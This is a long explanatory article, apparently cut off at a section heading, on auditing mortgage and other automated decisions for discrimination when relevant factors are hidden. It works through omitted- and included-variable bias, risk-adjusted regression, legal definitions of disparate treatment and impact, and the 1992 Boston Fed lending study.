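# Measuring discrimination in automated decisions when important factors are hidden

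## What the auditor sees and what stays hidden

Measuring discrimination means working out, from records or experiments, whether a person, a company or a piece of software treats people differently because of the group they belong to. The work usually starts from a gap, such as a bank refusing one group of applicants more often than another, or a hiring tool rejecting more women than men. An auditor (anyone outside the decision who tries to judge it) can conclude little from the gap alone, because the groups may differ in ways that bear on the decision, and the auditor rarely has all the information the decision-maker had. A *hidden factor*, which statisticians often call an unobserved confounder, is something that influenced a decision or its outcome, differs between the groups and is missing from the auditor's data.

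Economists have argued for decades about hidden factors in US mortgage lending, where the law makes lenders report their decisions. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) reports that lenders refused about 18 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of White applicants in 2018 and 2019. *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues, 2025) found that 8.3 percent of Black borrowers and 2.3 percent of White borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on their payments within two years. Because of how mortgage decisions are made, neither gap is enough to prove that lenders were biased against Black applicants or too generous to them.

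### Who decides on a mortgage

An applicant first talks to a loan officer or fills in an online form, and gets a quick screening based on a credit score and stated income. Some people give up at this point and never appear in application records. Those who go on submit a formal application with pay stubs, tax returns and account statements. The loan officer helps with the paperwork but does not make the final decision. As Bhutta and colleagues describe it, the details go into an automated underwriting system (AUS), software that recommends whether to accept the application, and the documents go to a separate underwriting department.

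The most widely used AUS is Desktop Underwriter, which belongs to Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders. The software estimates the risk of default and checks whether the loan meets the relevant programme's rules. Its inputs include the applicant's credit history, the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's price), the debt-to-income ratio (monthly debt payments as a share of income) and the applicant's liquid reserves. Fair lending rules bar the software from using race, ethnicity or stand-ins for them such as the neighbourhood.

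The recommendation does not bind the lender. An underwriter may refuse an application that the software passed, perhaps because the appraisal came in low or nobody could verify the income. Many lenders also add their own stricter standards, called overlays. An underwriter may also approve an application that the software did not pass, for instance when the applicant has a good explanation for an old missed payment. Fannie Mae's *Comprehensive Risk Assessment* (2025) leaves the duty to approve or decline with the lender in every case.

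A borrower's reserves are an important factor that a mortgage lender can read off a bank statement but an auditor usually cannot see. Fannie Mae's *Minimum Reserve Requirements* (2024) defines reserves as the liquid assets a borrower has left after the purchase closes, measured in months of mortgage payments. Savings, shares and vested retirement money count, but a personal unsecured loan does not. An ordinary single-unit main home has no fixed minimum, while a two- to four-unit home requires six months. Reserves also predict default. The JPMorgan Chase Institute, the bank's research arm, found a three-year default rate of 1.8 percent among borrowers with less than one monthly payment in reserve, and 0.3 percent among those with three to four.

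### What the records hold

Most audits of US mortgage lending rely on HMDA data, the records that lenders must report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975. For a long time, these records gave each applicant's race, gender and income, some basic facts about the loan, and the decision. They showed that lenders refused Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as White applicants. According to the Boston Fed (2020), lenders replied that the records left out credit histories, debt burdens and loan-to-value ratios, and that these explained the difference. The records did leave these factors out, and economists at the Boston Fed collected the missing information from lenders to test the explanation.

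Since 2018 the data have included the credit score, the debt-to-income ratio, the loan-to-value ratio and the AUS result. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, decided to withhold credit scores and AUS results from the public to protect applicants' privacy, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB Issues Policy Guidance on HMDA Data Release* (2018) reported. It also releases other values, such as the loan amount, less precisely, under the guidance printed in the Federal Register (2019). Researchers within the Federal Reserve System can use a confidential version that keeps the detail.

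Even the confidential HMDA data that Bhutta and colleagues used did not show applicants' cash reserves, time in their current job or how well they could document their income. HMDA data also do not show whether borrowers repaid, so Elzayn and colleagues had to match approved applications to the files of companies that collect mortgage payments, using details such as the loan amount, date and postal code. Depending on the year, they could match only 47 to 67 percent of those companies' loans to a single application.

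Coverage is broad but leaves out some small lenders. The 2025 data come from about 4,768 lenders, according to the CFPB's *2025 HMDA Data on Mortgage Lending Now Available*. A CFPB rule exempts institutions with assets of $59 million or less from collecting data in 2026, and lenders with few loans may omit the newer fields. Coverage could shrink further because a March 2026 executive order, *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit*, directs the CFPB to consider exempting more of the smaller banks.

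### Notation

Five letters are enough to describe the problem.

- **G** is the group: 1 for the group that may face discrimination, 0 for the comparison group.
- **X** stands for the recorded factors, which both the lender and the auditor can see, such as the credit score.
- **U** stands for the hidden factors, which the auditor cannot see, such as reserves.
- **D** is the decision: 1 if the lender refuses, 0 if it approves.
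- **Y** is the outcome: 1 if the borrower defaults, 0 if not.

Elzayn and colleagues make the same division using different notation. The lender observes every factor, while the regulator observes only the group and the recorded factors. Nobody observes Y for the people the lender turned away, because a default can happen only after the lender has approved a loan and the applicant has taken it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

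### Four invented lenders

The lenders in this example are invented, and so are all the numbers. Each lender receives 1,000 applications from Green people and 1,000 from Blue people, and every applicant has the same credit score. Applicants differ only in their reserves, which the lender sees and the auditor does not. In both groups, 2 percent of people with high reserves would default, 8 percent of those with middling reserves and 20 percent of those with low reserves. (Real default rates are mostly lower; large ones make the arithmetic easier to follow.)

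At every lender, 600 Green applicants have high reserves, 200 have middle reserves and 200 have low reserves. Every lender approves the 800 with high or middle reserves. Twelve of those with high reserves and 16 of those with middle reserves default, so the default rate is 28 out of 800, or 3.5 percent. The lenders differ in which Blue people apply and how they treat them.

| Lender and group | Reserves: high / middle / low | Whom the lender approves | Share approved | Default rate among approved | Discriminates? |
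|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four, Green | 600 / 200 / 200 | High and middle | 80% | 3.5% | – |
| A, Blue | 450 / 150 / 400 | High and middle | 60% | 3.5% | No |
| B, Blue | 600 / 200 / 200 | High only | 60% | 2.0% | Yes |
| C, Blue | 600 / 200 / 200 | High and middle, except one in four refused at random | 60% | 3.5% | Yes |
| D, Blue | 550 / 50 / 400 | High and middle | 60% | 2.5% | No |

"Discriminates" here means disparate treatment: a Blue applicant faces a different rule from a Green applicant with the same reserves. Lender B has a double standard, because it demands high reserves from Blue applicants and accepts middling ones from Green applicants. Lender C has no stricter threshold. It simply turns away a quarter of the Blue people who qualify. Lenders A and D apply one rule to everybody, and the rule excludes more Blue people because more of them have low reserves. (Whether a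 lender may use such a rule at all is a separate legal question, about disparate impact.)

An auditor without the reserves column finds that Blue applicants are 20 percentage points more likely than Green applicants to be refused at each of the four lenders. Adding the default rates does not reliably show which lenders treat the groups differently. Lenders A and C have identical figures, with 60 percent approved and 3.5 percent in default, although A treats the groups alike and C does not. Only B holds Blue applicants to a higher standard, but D appears to as well, because Blue borrowers default less often than Green borrowers at both lenders.

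### The omitted-variable formula

How far can a hidden factor push the auditor's estimate? Suppose that the following equation describes the lender's decisions:

D = α + βG + γX + δU + e

The number α is a baseline. The auditor wants β, the extra chance of refusal that comes from being Blue when everything else is equal. The numbers γ and δ measure how much the recorded and the hidden factors raise the chance of refusal, and e covers accidents that have nothing to do with the group. Now compare Blue and Green applicants who have the same X. The baseline and the X term cancel, the accidents average out, and the remaining gap, which we can call b, is:

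b = β + δ × (average U among Blue applicants − average U among Green applicants)

An auditor who cannot see U can estimate b but cannot separate β from the omitted-variable bias added to it. This bias is the hidden factor's effect on the decision multiplied by the difference in that factor between the groups. It is therefore zero if lenders ignore the factor or if both groups have equal amounts of it.

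For the invented lenders, U is 1 for an applicant with low reserves and 0 for anyone else. Under the rule that Green applicants face, low reserves raise the probability of refusal from 0 to 1, so δ is 1. At lenders A and D, 40 percent of Blue applicants and 20 percent of Green applicants have low reserves. The bias is 1 × 0.20, or 20 points, which is the whole gap, so β is zero. At lenders B and C, the two groups have the same reserves, so the bias is zero and β is 20 points.

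The bias can also conceal discrimination. Suppose that only 100 of a lender's 1,000 Blue applicants had low reserves, and that the lender refused mortgages to those 100 and to another 100 who qualified, because they were Blue. It would refuse 20 percent of Blue applicants, the same as the Green rate, so the auditor would find no gap.

The equation assumes that U affects decisions in the same way for both groups, which may well be false if the lender discriminates. The split still holds if δ describes how the lender treats Green applicants and β is an average over the Blue applicants who applied. Bhutta and colleagues define disparate treatment similarly to this average, by asking whether a lender would have decided differently, on average, about an otherwise identical set of applicants of another race.

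Their data also show how much an audit's result can depend on which factors the auditor can include in X. With only the fields that HMDA data held before 2018, they could explain little of the difference in refusals between Black and White applicants. Once they added the credit score, the two ratios and the AUS result, they could explain more than three-quarters of it. The explained share rose because these factors had moved from U to X, while the lenders' decisions stayed the same.

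### Hidden from the auditor, or from the lender as well

The lender can see an applicant's reserves even when the auditor can't, but some things are hidden from both, such as whether the borrower will lose a job next spring. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) describes a credit score as a signal of how good a risk the applicant is, and that signal can also be wrong. Bhutta and colleagues count noise in credit reports among the inequities that can produce disparities even when no lender treats the groups differently.

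The two kinds of factor distort different tests. A factor the lender did not know about cannot have affected its decision, so δ is zero in the formula. The factor adds nothing to a gap in refusals, and the lender cannot use it as an excuse afterwards. But it can still affect who defaults. For example, if Blue workers are more exposed to layoffs than Green workers with the same score and reserves, Blue borrowers will default more often even if the lender treated everyone alike. An auditor who compares default rates may then conclude that the lender favoured Blue borrowers. A lender that suspects such a difference might be tempted to use group membership to estimate the risk it cannot see. That is also discrimination, and US law has prohibited it in housing since 1968.

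When software and people share a decision, a factor may be available to one but not the other. For example, a loan applicant's explanation for a missed payment reaches the underwriter but not the automated underwriting system. An auditor with every input to the software would still lack that explanation, which may have decided the case.

### Three kinds of access

What stays hidden depends on what the auditor is allowed to see. Researchers often classify access by how much of the system the auditor can examine. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) uses "black-box" for access that only lets the auditor send queries and read the answers, "white-box" for access to the whole model, and "grey-box" for anything in between. When factors are hidden, access to the records matters as much as access to the model, and most audits fall into one of three situations.

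**Decision logs only.** The auditor gets a file of past applications with some of their characteristics and the decisions, as with HMDA data. The applicants and decisions are real, but U is missing, and the formula applies in full. The file may have other defects. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and one predicting health coverage. They made only simple comparisons between groups, yet common ways of protecting privacy, such as trimming or anonymising individual records, could sharply increase the errors in the results. An auditor may therefore get the raw gap wrong even before considering hidden factors.

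With **outside queries**, the auditor writes applications, submits them and records the answers. Bowen, Price and colleagues took real applications from HMDA data, altered the race and the credit score, and asked commercial language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for lending recommendations. Because the auditor controls everything in the application, two versions of it can't differ in U. But the queries don't show who really applies, what an underwriter would do with the recommendation, or who repays.

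An auditor with the complete files and the working model is in the strongest position. They can check whether group membership is among the inputs, change it and run the model again. They would quickly find the double standard at the invented lender B, and a single reserves rule for both Blue and Green at lender A.

But the auditor could say that lender A's gap reflects a real difference in risk only if they knew that Blue applicants with low reserves default 20 percent of the time. The example stipulates that rate, but lender A has never lent to such a person. If their true default rate were 8 percent, the same as for the middle group, which the lender accepts, every file and every line of code at lender A would look exactly as it does now.

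The same difficulty exists outside the example. The government-backed underwriting systems do not use race, but Bhutta and colleagues calculate that if lenders had followed the systems' recommendations in 2018 and 2019, the gap in refusal rates between Black and White applicants would still have been about 9 percentage points. An auditor with full access to the software could confirm that race is not an input, but would need repayment records for people the software did not recommend to find out whether those 9 points match real differences in risk. Some of these records exist because underwriters sometimes overrule the software, but they choose those applicants for reasons that are often missing from the data too.

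## Choosing the kind of discrimination to measure and the factors to control for

The invented lender A refuses everyone with low reserves, so it turns away more Blue applicants than Green ones. Whether that counts as discrimination depends on the definition. An auditor has to choose a definition before running a regression, because it determines which applicants are comparable and therefore which factors to control for.

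### Treatment and impact

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, such as lender B's double standard, from disparate impact. A rule that does not mention a group has a disparate impact if it disadvantages that group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended the harm.

The leading case is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma for transfer to certain jobs. The requirement was the same for everyone, but Black employees were less likely to have a diploma, partly because of discrimination in schools. The Supreme Court found that the diploma had no bearing on whether someone could do the work, and ruled against the company.

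*Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues) divides the legal test for disparate impact into three steps. First, the plaintiff shows that a rule falls more heavily on one group. The defendant must then justify the rule by a legitimate goal. Even if the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can win by pointing to a workable alternative that does less harm. The doctrine comes from statutes on particular fields, such as employment and housing, and does not cover every decision.

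*The rise and potential fall of disparate impact lending litigation* argues that this kind of proof suits loans especially well and offers a way to deal with unconscious bias. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) makes a similar case for AI, where bias can come from training data or the algorithm's design. It also argues that an executive order by President Trump misunderstands the law on disparate impact.

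### Taste and statistics

Economists have mostly classified discrimination by motive. Gary Becker, who began this work in the 1950s, studied *taste-based* discrimination, in which the decision-maker dislikes dealing with a group. In the early 1970s, Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow separately described *statistical* discrimination, in which the decision-maker may have nothing against the group but uses membership as an easy way to estimate something they can't observe. Chicago Booth Review's *We've Been Underestimating Discrimination* gives the example of a manager who won't hire a young woman as a deputy. His discrimination is taste-based if he simply prefers working with young men, but statistical if he expects her to leave after a few years to start a family.

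The belief behind statistical discrimination can be accurate or false. Better information might correct a false belief but would not remove a dislike, so the reason for the discrimination matters when choosing a remedy. It matters less for the audit, because a lender that refuses Blue applicants out of dislike and one that refuses them because it thinks they will lose their jobs are both committing disparate treatment, and the gap in refusals may be the same.

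### Discrimination inherited from earlier decisions

Taste-based and statistical discrimination both happen when somebody makes the decision. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, also count what a decision inherits from other decisions, such as those of schools and earlier employers. They start from the *total* gap between equally qualified members of two groups and split it in two. For lending, with every term an approval rate among equally qualified applicants, the split is:

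total gap = (Blue under the Blue rule − Blue under the Green rule) + (Blue under the Green rule − Green under the Green rule)

The first bracket is *direct* discrimination, the part that comes from the lender using a different rule for Blue people. The second is *systemic* discrimination, the gap that would remain if the lender applied the Green rule to everyone, because equally qualified Blue people have worse files. Under this definition, software that ignores group membership does not discriminate directly, but it can still produce a lot of systemic discrimination. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) calls direct discrimination "ex-post" and total discrimination "ex-ante".

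The split depends on how the researcher chooses to define "equally qualified." Bohren and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary economists who study whether doctors recommend cancer screening fairly. The first gives doctors identical files for Black and White patients and finds slight discrimination against White patients. The second has the patients tell identical medical histories to a nurse, who writes the files. Black patients then get fewer recommendations, because the nurse describes White patients' histories in more serious language. The third compares patients who have cancer and finds a much larger gap against Black patients, who are less likely to know their family's medical history. All three can be right, because each compares patients who are equal in a different way.

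Past discrimination can affect a lending decision in two ways. It can distort the lender's information about an applicant, for example if a Blue applicant who would repay has a poor credit score because earlier lenders turned them away. Or it can change the applicant's ability to repay, for example if years of low pay have left them without savings. An auditor who compares people at equal risk of default can catch the first problem but will treat the second as a legitimate difference.

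In an experiment from the 2023 version of their paper, Bohren and colleagues asked hiring managers to rate three sets of résumés. The first set had typically White names, and the second had typically Black names and the same distribution of work experience. The third had typically Black names and less experience, based on how often entry-level employers had turned Black applicants away in an earlier study. The managers rated the first two sets about equally but rated the third roughly 20 percent of a standard deviation below the first, even though the researchers had told them why the experience differed. The latest version replaces this experiment with field experiments, in which discrimination accumulated over several rounds of hiring. Employers discriminated more against inexperienced workers, which kept those workers from gaining the experience that later employers rewarded.

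*Treatment effects without multicollinearity* (2024) applies the same split to earnings. It estimates that direct discrimination costs Black workers $2,230 a year and total discrimination costs them $3,740. Like any estimate from records, both figures could include the effects of hidden factors.

### One lender, several verdicts

These definitions give different results for Lender A, which turns away 200 of its 1,000 Green applicants and 400 of its 1,000 Blue applicants for low reserves. Suppose Blue people have lower reserves only because past employers underpaid them.

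| What the auditor holds equal | Green approved | Blue approved | Verdict on lender A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score and reserves | Same at each level | Same at each level | No disparate treatment |
| Risk, if 20% of people with low reserves would default | Same at each level | Same at each level | Risk justifies the gap |
| Risk, if only 8% of them would default | 50% of those at 8% risk | 27% of those at 8% risk | Unjustified disparate impact |
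| Qualification before the unfair pay | 80% | 60% | Systemic discrimination |

In the third row, people with low reserves are as safe as people with middle reserves, whom the lender accepts. At the 8 percent risk level, the lender therefore approves 200 of the 400 Green people and 150 of the 550 Blue people. The reserves rule has the same defect as the diploma rule in *Griggs*. A real defendant might still offer other justifications, so the table alone would not settle the legal question.

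Researchers also disagree about whether to compare people with the same outcome or the same risk. Bohren and colleagues suggest that an auditor can approximate the legal idea of disparate impact by comparing people with the same underlying productivity, which in lending means the ability to repay. Some studies do this by comparing people who would have had the same outcome. Jung and colleagues object that nobody knows the outcome at the time of the decision, so they compare people with the same risk instead. At lender A, with the 20 percent default rate, the lender approves 772 of the 932 Green applicants who would repay, or 83 percent, but only 579 of the 899 Blue applicants who would repay, or 64 percent. Yet it treats any two people with the same risk identically. The gap arises because more of the Blue applicants who would repay were in the high-risk group, and the lender could not tell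 which people in that group would repay. Risk is the better basis for judging the lender's own conduct, since the lender can act only on what it could have known.

The choice also matters with real data. Elzayn and colleagues applied six definitions of fairness to US mortgages and reached markedly different conclusions.

### When a control hides discrimination

An auditor who controls for everything in the file to avoid omitted-variable bias can miss discrimination. Suppose lender E refuses everyone from the Southside district, where 700 of its 1,000 Blue applicants and 300 of its 1,000 Green applicants live. People from Southside repay as reliably as anyone else. The lender approves 30 percent of Blue applicants and 70 percent of Green ones, but the gap disappears once the auditor controls for postcode, because the lender refuses both groups in Southside and approves both elsewhere.

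This is *included-variable bias*, in which the auditor controls for a factor that does not justify the decision, so the estimate leaves out the harm done by using that factor. Jung and colleagues work through a simplified version of *Griggs*. Half the employees are Black, half have diplomas, and ρ is the correlation between being Black and having a diploma. Only people with diplomas can be promoted, and their chances rise steadily with experience, from 0 for the newest employee to 1 for the longest-serving. If the auditor controls for both experience and diplomas, the racial gap is zero. If the auditor controls only for experience, the gap is ρ/2. For example, if ρ is −0.4, then 30 percent of Black and 70 percent of White employees have diplomas, the company promotes 15 and 35 percent of them, and the gap is 20 percentage points. The gap of zero correctly shows that the company treated people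 with the same diploma status and experience alike, but it is the wrong measure of whether the diploma rule was fair.

The legal scholar Ian Ayres, who has written about this problem since at least 2005, chooses the controls according to the kind of discrimination being tested. To test for disparate treatment, the auditor controls for every factor that might have influenced the decision, except group membership and obvious stand-ins for it. To test for disparate impact, the auditor controls only for factors that the decision-maker can plausibly justify. An impact test of lender E therefore leaves out the postcode. Controlling for postcode can also hide disparate treatment if the lender picked Southside because Blue people live there.

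In a talk about police stops, Ayres showed how much the choice of controls can matter. According to Harvard Law Record's *Ayres uncovers hidden bias in racial stats*, leaving out controls he considered unjustified raised one estimated effect of being Hispanic by more than 400 percent. The estimate's t-statistic, which measures how clearly it stands out from chance, rose from 1.54 to 7.62. A t-statistic below about 2 is usually considered too weak to count as evidence.

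Many factors are partly justified, so controlling for them either fully or not at all is too crude. Missing paperwork may make a loan riskier, for example, but a lender may penalise it far more than the risk warrants. Harvard Law Record reports that Ayres would keep such a factor but cap its effect, a technique he calls "capped coefficients". If the extra risk justified raising the chance of refusal by 5 percentage points and the lender had raised it by 30, the auditor would allow for only 5. This requires a defensible estimate of each factor's justified effect, which an auditor seldom has.

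### Comparing decisions at equal risk

Risk-adjusted regression, the method that Jung and colleagues developed, takes these figures from the outcomes. It has two main steps. In the first, the auditor takes the people whose outcomes are on record, which in lending means approved borrowers, and uses all the recorded data to build a model of who defaults. The model then gives every applicant, including those the lender refused, an estimated risk R. In the second step, the auditor drops all the separate controls and compares decisions at equal risk. In the same notation as the omitted-variable formula, the simplest version is:

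D = θ₀ + θG + g(R) + e

Here θ₀ is a baseline, and g is the curve that best describes how refusals rise with risk. θ is the extra chance of refusal for Blue applicants at the same estimated risk. A postcode that does not predict default has no effect on R, so it cannot account for the gap. Missing paperwork affects R only to the extent that it predicts default.

An earlier version of the paper, *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018), applies the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they suspect the person has a weapon. They frisked 44 percent of the White people they stopped, 57 percent of the Black people and 58 percent of the Hispanic people. The odds of a frisk (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were therefore about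 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic people as for White people.

When the researchers ran an ordinary regression that controlled for nearly everything on the officers' forms, the ratio fell to about 1.2. They then estimated each person's chance of carrying a weapon, using a model built on the frisks from 2008 and 2009, and compared people stopped in the next two years who had the same estimated chance. The ratio rose to about 2. It exceeded the raw figure because an estimated 2.7 percent of the White people whom police stopped were armed, compared with 1.5 percent of Black and 1.7 percent of Hispanic people. The regression had hidden much of the gap by controlling for entries such as "furtive movements", which differed by race but did little to predict whether someone had a weapon.

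To check the method, the researchers simulated frisks in which race played no direct part. Among people at equal risk of carrying a weapon, the odds of being frisked were still 1.6 times as high for Black people and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic people as for white people, because the simulated officers responded to factors that had little to do with weapons. Risk adjustment recovered these figures almost exactly. The regression with all the controls found almost no gap, which was correct for disparate treatment but greatly understated the disparate impact.

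A single measure of discrimination can still hide differences between risk levels. In the real data, police frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than equally low-risk Black people, but the order was reversed at high risk. Which group fared worse overall therefore depends on how the auditor averages over risk levels. The method also treats risk as the only legitimate reason for a decision. If officers had good reason to frisk more people in some places, the auditor would have to control for location, which might reintroduce included-variable bias. Adding this control left the ratio at about 2.0 for Black people and lowered it from 1.9 to 1.6 for Hispanic people.

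### What risk adjustment assumes about hidden factors

The first step estimates risk from people who received one decision and applies the estimate to people who received the other. For lending, this requires that approved and refused applicants in the same group with the same recorded data would default at the same rate if given loans. Statisticians call this assumption *ignorability*. It fails if the lender used a hidden factor that predicts default.

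This can badly mislead an auditor of lender A who cannot see reserves. Suppose 20 percent of people with low reserves would default. Every applicant has the same credit score, and 3.5 percent of approved borrowers default in both groups, so the model gives everyone a risk of 3.5 percent. The auditor then finds that Blue applicants are 20 percentage points more likely than Green applicants to be refused at the same estimated risk. But the true average risk is 10.1 percent for Blue applicants and 6.8 percent for Green applicants, and lender A treats people at the same true risk alike. Seeing reserves would not fully solve the problem, because lender A has no repayment records for people with low reserves.

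Jung and colleagues therefore add a third step, a sensitivity analysis. In one test, they deleted 20 entries about the circumstances of each stop from the simulated data, and the estimates hardly changed. Few of those entries were common, differed by race and predicted weapons all at once. The disparities in the real data also remained when they assumed a hidden factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. In a later analysis, Jung and colleagues found that the result was less robust in the precincts where the largest share of people stopped were not White. An average error of 0.7 percentage points in the estimated risk there could be enough to reverse it.

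The police results offer mortgage auditors only limited reassurance. In the JPMorgan Chase Institute's data, borrowers with low reserves defaulted six times as often as those with more. Controlling for credit scores would remove some of that difference, but reserves could still be a stronger hidden factor than the hypothetical one in the police study.

### Whether race can be a cause

Saying that a lender refused someone because of their race is a causal claim, and people disagree about what such a claim means. Researchers testing a medicine compare outcomes with and without it, and they control only for factors fixed before the patient took it. But race comes before almost everything in a loan file. It can affect where people grow up, which schools they attend and what they earn, so their income, credit score and reserves are partly consequences of it. Controlling for these factors removes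 part of race's effect, but without those controls, the estimate combines any discrimination by the lender with the effects of race earlier in the applicant's life.

It is also unclear what else the auditor should imagine changing along with an applicant's race, such as the applicant's parents or the street where they grew up. Jung and colleagues consider it difficult, and perhaps impossible, to rigorously define the effect of race on a decision.

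The main reply is to study the effect of *perceived* characteristics instead, as D. James Greiner and Donald Rubin did in a 2011 paper that Jung and colleagues cite. Disparate treatment depends on what the underwriter believes about the applicant's race, and that belief has a definite starting point. The income and credit score were already in the file when the underwriter opened it, so the underwriter's perception did not affect them, and the auditor can safely control for them. An experimenter can also change the perception by putting a different name on the same application. Bohren and colleagues define what audit studies measure as the effect of perceived group membership with everything else the decision-maker sees held fixed.

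This makes the question clear for one person at one moment, and the auditor has to specify both. Suppose a loan officer meets the applicants first and helps Green people more with their paperwork. Perceived race has then already affected the quality of the files when they reach the underwriter. An auditor studying only the underwriter should control for file quality, but an auditor studying the lender as a whole should not, because the control would hide the effect of the loan officer's help.

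The same distinction applies to mortgage studies. Bhutta and colleagues were measuring disparate treatment, so credit scores belonged among their controls. Chicago Booth Review reports that the journalist Michael Hobbes ridiculed their work for controlling for credit scores, a common complaint, because he saw the scores as products of other racist systems. His objection would be a good one if they had presented their result as a measure of all the discrimination that Black applicants face.

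An auditor who measures disparate impact can largely avoid the dispute. The *Griggs* calculation requires only a correlation between race and diplomas, whatever its cause. Risk-adjusted regression compares groups at equal risk without estimating an effect of race.

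## Comparing approval rates after controls: the Boston mortgage study

The most direct way to look for disparate treatment in past decisions is a *benchmark test*. The auditor compares how often a lender refuses each group, after controlling for the recorded factors. The remaining gap, called *excess denials*, is the estimate of discrimination. The test requires no experiment or repayment records. US regulators allow statistics like these to establish disparate treatment if the analysis "controls for possible legitimate explanations", according to a policy statement quoted by the Cato Institute.

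### How the test works

An auditor carries out a benchmark test in five steps.

1. Choose one decision, such as whether to approve a formal application for a home loan, and collect every case or a random sample.
2. Record what the decision-maker knew at that moment. In a test for disparate treatment, this means everything that might have influenced the decision.
3. Fit an equation that predicts refusal from those factors and from group membership.
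4. Convert the group's coefficient into a difference in refusal rates for a stated set of applicants.
5. Change the controls, the form of the equation and the sample, and see whether the gap survives.

The straight-line equation behind the omitted-variable formula can predict a chance of refusal below 0 or above 1. Most auditors therefore use a *logit regression*, which works with odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + βG + γX

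Here p is the chance of refusal, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. Belonging to the group multiplies the odds of refusal by e^β, so β no longer measures a gap in percentage points. A β of 0.68, for example, roughly doubles the odds. An applicant who would otherwise have a 10 percent chance of refusal then has an 18 percent chance, but someone at 1 percent rises only to 2 percent, and someone at 90 percent to 95. Because the same β implies different percentage-point gaps for different people, the auditor has to say whose gap they are reporting.

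### What the Boston Fed collected

In 1990, lenders around Boston refused about 30 percent of Black and Hispanic applicants and 11 percent of White applicants. Munnell, Browne and colleagues (1992), in *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, set out to add the factors that lenders said were missing from HMDA data. They asked lenders, underwriters and bank examiners what mattered in a mortgage decision and used the answers to write 38 additional questions about each application, covering debts, assets, credit history, employment, the property and mortgage insurance.

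The researchers sent the questions to the 131 lenders that had received at least 25 mortgage applications. They wanted data on every Black and Hispanic applicant, about 1,100 people, and on a random sample of 3,300 White applicants. They needed so many White applicants because lenders refused few of them, and the researchers needed enough refusals to learn what leads to one when race is not a factor. They decided against matching each Black or Hispanic applicant with a similar White one, because they would have had to choose in advance which similarities mattered.

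Lenders copied the answers from their own files, which took about an hour per loan. Removing refinancings, withdrawn applications and incomplete records left 722 Black and Hispanic applicants and 2,340 White applicants.

The lenders had been partly right that differences between applicants explained the gap in refusals. Even among approved applicants, 23 percent of Black and Hispanic people had a poor credit history, compared with 15 percent of White people. The median loan was 85 percent of the home's value for these Black and Hispanic borrowers and 77 percent for the White borrowers. Before controls, lenders refused Black and Hispanic applicants 2.7 times as often as White applicants. Controls for finances, employment, property and neighbourhood reduced the ratio to about 1.6.

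The coefficient for race was 0.68, with a t-statistic of 5, so the result was unlikely to be due to chance. Being Black or Hispanic raised the average chance of refusal by 56 percent, compared with 35 percent for self-employment and 114 percent for a bankruptcy or other public record of default.

Lenders approved 97 percent of the Black and Hispanic applicants who had unblemished files. But fewer than one applicant in five had such a file. More than half of the applications exceeded one of the usual limits on housing costs or total debts, though lenders could waive these limits if the applicant had other strengths. Munnell and colleagues concluded that lenders overlooked flaws more readily for White applicants. This kind of discrimination is hard to find by reading individual files, since nearly every refused applicant has some flaw that could justify the refusal.

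### Why the gap is sometimes six points and sometimes eight

The 1992 paper's best-known result is a refusal rate of 17 percent instead of 11, a gap of 6 percentage points. In the version that the *American Economic Review* published in 1996, the gap is roughly 8 points. The estimates differ mainly because the researchers started from different groups' applications.

The smaller figure is based on White applicants. If people with their characteristics had been Black or Hispanic, lenders would have refused an estimated 17 percent of them instead of 11 percent. The larger figure is based on the Black and Hispanic applicants, and its calculation already appears in the 1992 paper. The researchers fitted an equation to White applicants only, then entered each Black or Hispanic applicant's details. The predicted refusal rate was 20.2 percent and the actual rate was 28.1 percent, which leaves 7.9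 points unexplained.

White applicants generally had stronger files, and a logit coefficient adds fewer percentage points when the chance of refusal is very low. The 8-point figure is closer to β as defined in the omitted-variable formula, which is an average over the people who might have faced discrimination. If no hidden factor contributed to that figure, lenders refused about 57 of the 722 Black and Hispanic applicants because of their race.

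Ratios are even more sensitive to the starting point. A gap of 7.9 points between refusal rates of 28.1 and 20.2 percent gives a ratio of 1.4. Adding the same gap to the White refusal rate of 10.3 percent in the final sample gives 18.2 percent, and a ratio of 1.8. An auditor should therefore report both refusal rates as well as the ratio.

### The critics and the re-analyses

The Boston Fed released most of its data to researchers in 1993, and critics soon reran the regressions. Browne and Tootell (1995), two of the original researchers, published replies to each of the main critics. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, published its own assessment, *An Evaluation of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's Study* (Glennon and Stengel 1994). Some critics argued from default rates, which is a different test, but most objected to the regression or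 its data.

The table shows how some of the suggested changes affected the odds of refusal for Black and Hispanic applicants, relative to White applicants with the same recorded factors. A value of 1 means no gap. The starting values differ because the OCC economists used only about half of the applications.

| Change to the analysis | Who ran it | Odds ratio before | Odds ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
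| Drop extreme values | Browne and Tootell | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Use one critic's corrected data | Browne and Tootell | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Drop two lenders with many Black and Hispanic applicants | Browne and Tootell | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Allow for negotiated down payments | Browne and Tootell | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Add thresholds, education and other new terms | Glennon and Stengel | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Control for information the lender could not verify | Browne and Tootell | 1.9 | 1.8 |
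| Control for whether credit history met the lender's guidelines | Browne and Tootell | 1.9 | 1.6 |

### Missing variables

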